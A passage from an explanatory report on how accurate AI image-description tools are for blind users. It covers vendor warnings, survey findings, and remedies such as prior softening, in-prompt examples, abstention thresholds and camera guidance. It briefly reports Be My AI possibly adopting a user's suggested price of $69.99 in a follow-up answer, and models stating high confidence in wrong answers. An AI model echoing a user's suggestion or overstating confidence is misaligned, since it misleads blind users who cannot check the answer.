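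Apple promotes VoiceOver's new descriptions of scanned bills and personal records but puts its safety warning in a footnote. Meta advertises its glasses as a way to live "with greater independence", while its *How to use detailed responses on AI glasses* warns that responses may be inaccurate and that people should not use them as a mobility aid. Meta advises people using walking directions on its display glasses to check the directions against their surroundings and follow posted signs, which a blind person may be unable to do.

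Google's *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings*, the help page for its Android description app, is more specific about causes. It lists poor lighting, blur, low resolution and obstructions, and says an image's contents and composition may also affect the results. It does not identify which contents cause problems, and it has no warning about medicines or road crossings.

None of these pages gives an error rate for any task. They list uses to avoid, but are little help to someone deciding whether to trust a tool with a soup can or an electricity bill. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents said they would mostly rely on AI for a medicine label. This suggests that the prohibitions have limited effect, though Garg and colleagues did not ask whether respondents had read them.

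### Whether a flawed description is better than none

The benefits are large and frequent. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same 14 interviews, reports that people used Be My AI to learn the layout of microwave buttons, tell similar cans apart and choose matching clothes. One participant valued being able to work out what was in a picture on her own, which she could not do before. Möller describes smart glasses as a great leap in participation for many blind people, although she has chosen not to own a pair. A first-person account from the Southeast ADA Center describes asking the glasses to find a set of keys when no sighted person is around.

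Without a description, people doing such tasks often have to wait for help or go without the information. The person with the tax forms could not read them with a screen reader at all. A description with an error may still let someone do most of a task alone, and some errors, such as choosing the wrong soup for dinner, do little harm. Sighted helpers also make mistakes, and they are not always available.

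Sometimes another tool is a better fallback than a person. Möller would not use the glasses to read a newspaper article, because AI systems interpret and rearrange text instead of reading it word for word. She would choose a different app for that. Several participants in Xie and colleagues' study stressed that a description cannot replace a cane, a guide dog or mobility training. Be My AI might report stairs ahead without indicating how far away they are or whether they go up or down, which a cane or dog can reveal.

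In one respect, the case against relying on the tools becomes stronger as they improve, because users may check fewer answers. Suppose an old tool is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 answers, and its user, knowing this, checks them all. A new tool is wrong in only 10, and its user checks one answer in 20 at random. If a check always reveals an error, the first user accepts no false answers, while the second accepts nine or ten. However, the second user makes 950 fewer checks, which saves more than 31 hours if each check takes two minutes.

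The second user is clearly better off when identifying soup cans, but with medicine, one of those nine or ten errors could outweigh all the time saved. People can reduce this risk by checking every answer that could cause serious harm, however convincing it is. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants instead seeks sighted help when an answer seems wrong and the matter is important. This takes less effort, but it doesn't catch a rare, fluent error that seems right.

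### Harms that nobody can report

The true share of BLV users harmed could be higher or lower than the 21% who reported a harmful mistake. Anyone who took the wrong dose, felt unwell and blamed something else would not have reported it, and some of those who did report a mistake may have caught it before it did any damage. Like the diary studies, these surveys and interviews also miss people who gave up on the tools.

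Respondents are even less able to judge whether an image was unusual. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study wondered whether apparent inaccuracies were due to "my picture taking skills". In Garg and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 86 respondents were unsure how much rotation affected captions. People can learn about some capture problems from an app's feedback or a sighted helper, but unusual content is harder to recognise because they would need the information missing from the description to know that the scene is odd.

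Most of the reported errors on unusual things involve people's own belongings, such as the white cane and the T-shirt, because the owners knew what the objects were and could recognise a wrong description. If an app said that a stranger's three-legged dog had four legs, a blind passer-by would probably have no reason to doubt it, and the error would never appear in a survey.

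## Trials of remedies

People cannot report errors they don't notice, so a remedy has to prevent those errors or give users a reason to doubt the answer. Remedies can also have side effects, such as more mistakes on ordinary pictures or more refusals, and a test of only unusual pictures would miss these.

### Softening a model's expectations

Ma and colleagues, whose ViSiP-Bench tests models on rare but possible scenes, also developed Model-Aware Prior Softening (MAPS), a training method to reduce the errors. MAPS teaches a model about exceptions to its strongest expectations. In Bayesian terms, it changes the prior but not the visual evidence.

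For each common expectation on a list, such as that water flows downward, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a question with ten possible answers. The model to be trained answers these questions. If it gives any one answer a probability above 90%, MAPS selects that expectation for softening. Claude writes 20 one-sentence descriptions of real situations that contradict each selected expectation, and the model trains on the full set of sentences twice. The training adjusts only a small set of added parameters and uses no images.

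MAPS raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on ViSiP-Bench from 44.64% to 51.85%, close to the 53.17% that the 14-billion-parameter version scored without MAPS. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 51.3% to 59.0%, and five other models gained between 3.6 and 8.2 percentage points.

The gains came almost entirely from models giving the expected answer less often. The rate at which InternVL3.5-8B repeated the answer it gave without the picture fell from 47.2% to 39.1%. If it had simply learned to guess exceptions, it would also have done better without the pictures, but its correct answers without them rose only from 156 to 158 out of 4,500. The models could hardly have learned from sentences how to extract new details from images, so at least some of the evidence must already have been available to them.

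Two alternative methods directly train a model to avoid the expected answer. Post-hoc penalises answers the model would also give for an empty image, and NaPO trains the model to prefer answers based on the picture. The table shows how each method affected Qwen3-VL-8B's performance on rare scenes, on a test of visual reasoning (MMMU-Pro) and on questions about ordinary photographs (RealWorldQA).

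| Training | Rare scenes | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 55.9% | 71.5% |
| MAPS | 59.0% | 56.8% | 71.7% |
| NaPO | 57.3% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| Post-hoc | 61.9% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

Post-hoc did best on rare scenes but lost 18 percentage points on ordinary photographs, which is too large a loss for a description tool. MAPS lost at most 1.6 points on any general test, for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar. When Ma and colleagues softened more expectations by lowering the selection threshold from 90% to 50%, accuracy on rare scenes rose to 60.9%, but the MMMU-Pro score fell to 50.9%.

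ViSiP-Bench may overstate how well MAPS works, because the training sentences and the test questions seem to come from the same list of expectations. Ma and colleagues kept the training scenes separate from the test scenes, but a model could still do worse on expectations that are not on Claude's list.

Methods that leave the model's parameters alone helped less. The best one runs the model a second time on a distorted copy of the picture and subtracts those scores from the original ones, which suppresses answers that don't depend on the picture's details. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 55.5% but required more computation. Telling the model to focus on the image added only 1.7 points, and the careful prompts in VLMBias had a similarly small effect. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 43.1%. Reasoning had slightly improved results on CounterCount's edited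 pictures, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Solved examples in the prompt

The solved examples that Wang and colleagues used to diagnose errors are also a remedy. With 16 of them, accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and edited pictures rose in all five model families tested at around 30 billion parameters. The gain ranged from 9.7 percentage points for Qwen3-VL 32B to 30.3 for Qwen3.5 27B, which went from 44.1% to 74.5%. Gemma-4 31B reached the highest accuracy, 86.6%.

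Wang and colleagues explain the effect as a shift between strategies. To answer a question about legs, a model can recall the usual number for that animal or count the legs in the picture. If D stands for the examples, the probability of a right answer is

p(right | D) = p(right | recall) × p(recall | D) + p(right | count) × p(count | D)

Suppose a model answers from recall 80% of the time and counts the other 20%, and its counts are right 70% of the time. If recall is always right for ordinary animals and always wrong for edited ones, the model will answer correctly for 94% of ordinary animals and 14% of edited ones. If the examples make it count 70% of the time, its accuracy rises to 49% on edited animals but falls to 79% on ordinary ones. The examples make the model rely more on the picture, which helps only as much as its counting is reliable.

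With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs rose by 32.6 percentage points on edited animals and fell by 7.0 on ordinary ones. At those rates, the examples raise overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures show an animal with an unusual number of legs. The share is far smaller in everyday photographs, so a tool that always used these examples would miscount more animals than it would without them.

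The remedy did less harm on other tasks. The largest Qwen3-VL model also did slightly better on questions about colour, shape, direction or spatial relations in ordinary pictures. Small models benefited less, and the 8-billion-parameter version became 11.5 points less accurate at judging which way an object faced in edited pictures.

Wang and colleagues also chose examples from the same task as the question, with half of them edited where possible. People could ask a description tool about legs, colours or a use-by date, so it would need a way to choose suitable examples for each question.

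### Training on blind people's data

Some failures come from a lack of training on a particular kind of image, and these can be quick to fix. In a test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, a model that could barely read braille became fairly good at it after training on generated braille images.

Google has tried something similar on a much larger scale for Guided Vision, the camera feature it launched in its Gemini app on 1 October 2026. According to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), Google worked with Aira to train the feature. Aira spent tens of thousands of hours interpreting data, and more than 1,000 of its testers tried the model. Google also cites tests with blind and low-vision communities in countries including India, Brazil and Japan. These figures don't show how much more accurate the feature became.

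Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published 408 of the interactions from their study of Be My AI, including the photographs, the conversations and a record of whether each person got what they needed. Most earlier collections pair one photograph with one question. Researchers can use the new one to test whether a model recovers from a bad first photograph, though it is too small to be the main training data for a large model.

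Data from blind and low-vision (BLV) people should help most with photographs taken in unusual ways and with objects such as braille displays. It would help less with scenes that contradict expectations, such as a three-legged dog, because a random sample of everyday photographs contains very few of them. MAPS should help more with those scenes because its sentences describe rare situations, but they cannot teach a model to read a blurred label.

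### Withholding doubtful answers

A tool can also avoid errors by answering fewer questions. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A new rule then withholds 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. That leaves 70 right answers out of 75, so accuracy rises from 80% to 93%. The user gets 5 wrong answers instead of 20 but loses 10 right ones. Withholding 25 answers at random would leave accuracy at about 80%, so the gain depends on how well the rule picks out wrong answers.

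Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, the tool scores 80 − 20c without the rule and 70 − 5c with it. The rule is better whenever c is more than 2/3. For a single answer with a probability p of being right, the expected score is p − (1 − p) × c, so the tool should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

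If a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If a wrong medicine dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 99%, so the same threshold can't suit both soup cans and medicine.

The formula is useful only if the tool estimates p accurately, and its estimate is most likely to be wrong on unusual images. On VLMBias's altered pictures, the models that stated their confidence reported high confidence in mostly wrong answers, so a rule based on stated confidence would let most of these errors through. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are similarly unreliable when an unusual image looks much like a familiar one.

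Hong and Kacorri's product recogniser used a rule of this kind. It withheld a similar share of its answers to the system in the invented example, but the results were worse, with a quarter of the labels it gave still wrong. However, its refusals did less harm than the calculation assumes, because people could take another photograph.

Getting a VLM to decline to answer when it should has been harder. Instructions to express uncertainty helped little with the models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested, and an "Unsure" option helped little on Mayer and colleagues' scans.

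A tool could instead give every answer and mark the doubtful ones. In the example, the user would still get all 80 right answers, and 15 of the 20 wrong ones would come with a warning. Wording that stresses the chance of a mistake can help, as MacLeod and colleagues found with captions. But if the tool warned about every answer, people couldn't tell which ones to check.

A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems do not indicate how reliable each answer is and cannot interrupt a description to warn urgently of a hazard, according to the news report *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026). A general disclaimer in a manual cannot replace an indication of reliability for each answer, because it is the same for a clear photograph of a soup can and a blurred one of a pill bottle.

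Spoken warnings also have drawbacks. In *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a survey of 108 studies of navigation technology, Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) report that frequent audio alerts can overload blind travellers, who need their hearing to follow traffic and echoes. Adding a spoken confidence level to every sentence would make descriptions even longer. A short cue only for doubtful answers would be less of a burden.

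### Comparing several answers

Some participants in a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues checked the reliability of answers themselves by asking the same question again or trying another app. One asked about colours several times, especially blacks, greys and navy blues, and trusted the answer if it stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a tool could run such checks in the background or offer alternative answers.

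The value of a second answer depends on whether the two sources make the same mistakes. Suppose two apps each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they will agree on 64 questions, all answered correctly, and the user would know to doubt the other 36. If they always make the same errors, they will agree on all 100, and the user won't be able to detect the 20 wrong answers by comparing them.

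Asking one model repeatedly is closer to the second case, because models tend to repeat the same wrong answer, as they did on VLMBias. Different models can also share errors. All five models in Vo and colleagues' main test mostly gave the expected number of legs, so showing their answers side by side would have made the wrong answer, "four", look more reliable.

Asking a leading question is an even weaker way to check a description. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one participant asked whether it was actually $69.99, and the app then gave the lower figure. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the app had re-examined the picture or just repeated the participant's figure. Asking for the price again without suggesting a number would be safer.

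### Better photographs

Taking another photograph is one of the simplest remedies. In the diary part of the Be My AI study, the needed information was often missing from the first picture or unreadable, usually because it was text on packaging. Further photographs solved the problem in 66% of these cases (about 38 of 58).

Retaking photographs takes time and effort, and some people never got a usable picture. One participant tried many angles and distances with a bottle and asked the app how to improve the picture, without success. Another gave up after three photographs of a razor's box failed to capture the instructions. Users also have to realise that the first photograph was inadequate, and if the app answers confidently from a bad picture, they have no reason to take another.

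Advice on aiming the camera could shorten the process, but Be My AI's advice was too general. It suggested holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit, when the usual problem was that the object was out of focus or cut off. One participant wanted prompts like "tilt left" and "centered", which he already got from the iPhone's camera when taking ordinary pictures.

Guided Vision can give more specific help by prompting users to pan right, tilt down or step back to get a better view (Keverenge, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, 2026). Google is gradually introducing it on phones with Android 9 or later wherever Gemini Live, the app's voice conversation mode, is supported. Google recommends it for tasks such as reading nutrition labels, finding nearby objects, matching clothes and exploring an unfamiliar room, but warns people not to use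 it for navigation, to detect obstacles or in place of a cane (InternetUA, *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру*, 2026).

Pixel phones also have Guided Frame, which gives cues while someone takes a photograph and signals when the subject is in view, according to Google's *Use accessibility features with your Camera app*. But small print on a jar is harder to frame than a face, because the label may be on the far side and a cue to centre the jar would not reveal it.

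Garg and colleagues' product test gives a rough idea of the potential benefit of good guidance. GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of the products in clean photographs and 74.9% in flawed ones. If guidance turned half of the flawed photographs into clean ones, accuracy on the originally flawed group would rise to about 87%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because some packages are hard to photograph well. Guidance would do less for unusual content. A clearer picture of a three-legged dog gives a model stronger evidence, but models still make many mistakes on sharp pictures of such animals.

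### Recognisers that users teach

A teachable recogniser learns to identify a person's own belongings from pictures or videos that the person takes. A few pictures can be enough. When Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five example pictures of each object, it recognised assistive devices almost as well as ordinary objects, though not in cluttered scenes.

Be My AI could not learn from example pictures during Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, so participants described their belongings in words. After trying this in the laboratory, ten of the eleven said they expected to use it again, but participants used it in only 6.6% of their diary interactions. People have to know what an object looks like to describe its appearance, and one participant was unsure about her own keychain. Teaching the system with pictures would avoid this difficulty, but it requires usable pictures and some time for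 each object.

This remedy is best for things that people use repeatedly, such as a white cane that someone has to tell apart from others at a conference. It can't prepare a tool for objects the user has never encountered, and a user who has taught the tool to recognise a cane already knows what the object is.

### Steering the answer and asking a person

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues also examined whether blind people could get better answers by controlling how Be My AI replied. People could ask the app a question only after listening to a long, general description of the photograph, which more than half of the participants considered a serious limitation. Several favoured stating their goal, for example that they were on a low-carbohydrate diet, or breaking a task into smaller questions.

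Steering sometimes made answers more useful. One participant told the app that she was blind and couldn't see how her photograph was framed, and the app then described an object's position relative to the things around it. Another photographed her hand touching a bottle and asked which way to move it. But steering is a limited safeguard, because a person who asks for less detail may lose the one odd fact in the description, and a narrow question works only if the person already knows what to ask about.

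The study cannot show how much steering improved the results, because it had no comparison group. Participants got what they needed in 286 short diary conversations and did not in another 53. The remaining 24 conversations were long and had mixed results, and participants used the most steering techniques in them. They probably turned to the techniques when a task was already going badly, so this pattern does not mean the techniques were harmful. The techniques took practice, and participants used them less when in a hurry.

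Participants' ratings were also an unreliable guide to whether an answer had worked. In the laboratory, one person rated a description of the room as helpful even though she could not find the door using only the app's replies. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that people may want to be positive about the technology they are testing.

Participants preferred to ask a person for help with some tasks. At least two relied on sighted help for medication because they did not want to risk an error. Be My AI also referred people to a professional when they wanted advice about medicines. Products increasingly combine AI and human help, and Disability World's *assistive tech for blind people 2026* (2026) notes that ordinary-looking glasses can now call a volunteer.

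Handing questions over to a person works well with a rule that withholds doubtful answers. In the earlier example, the tool gave 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and withheld 25. If a sighted helper answered 24 of those 25 correctly, the user would get 94 right answers out of 100, compared with 80 from the tool alone. The user would have to make 25 requests for help, each of which may involve delay and loss of privacy. The helper would not see the 5 wrong answers that the tool gave with confidence.
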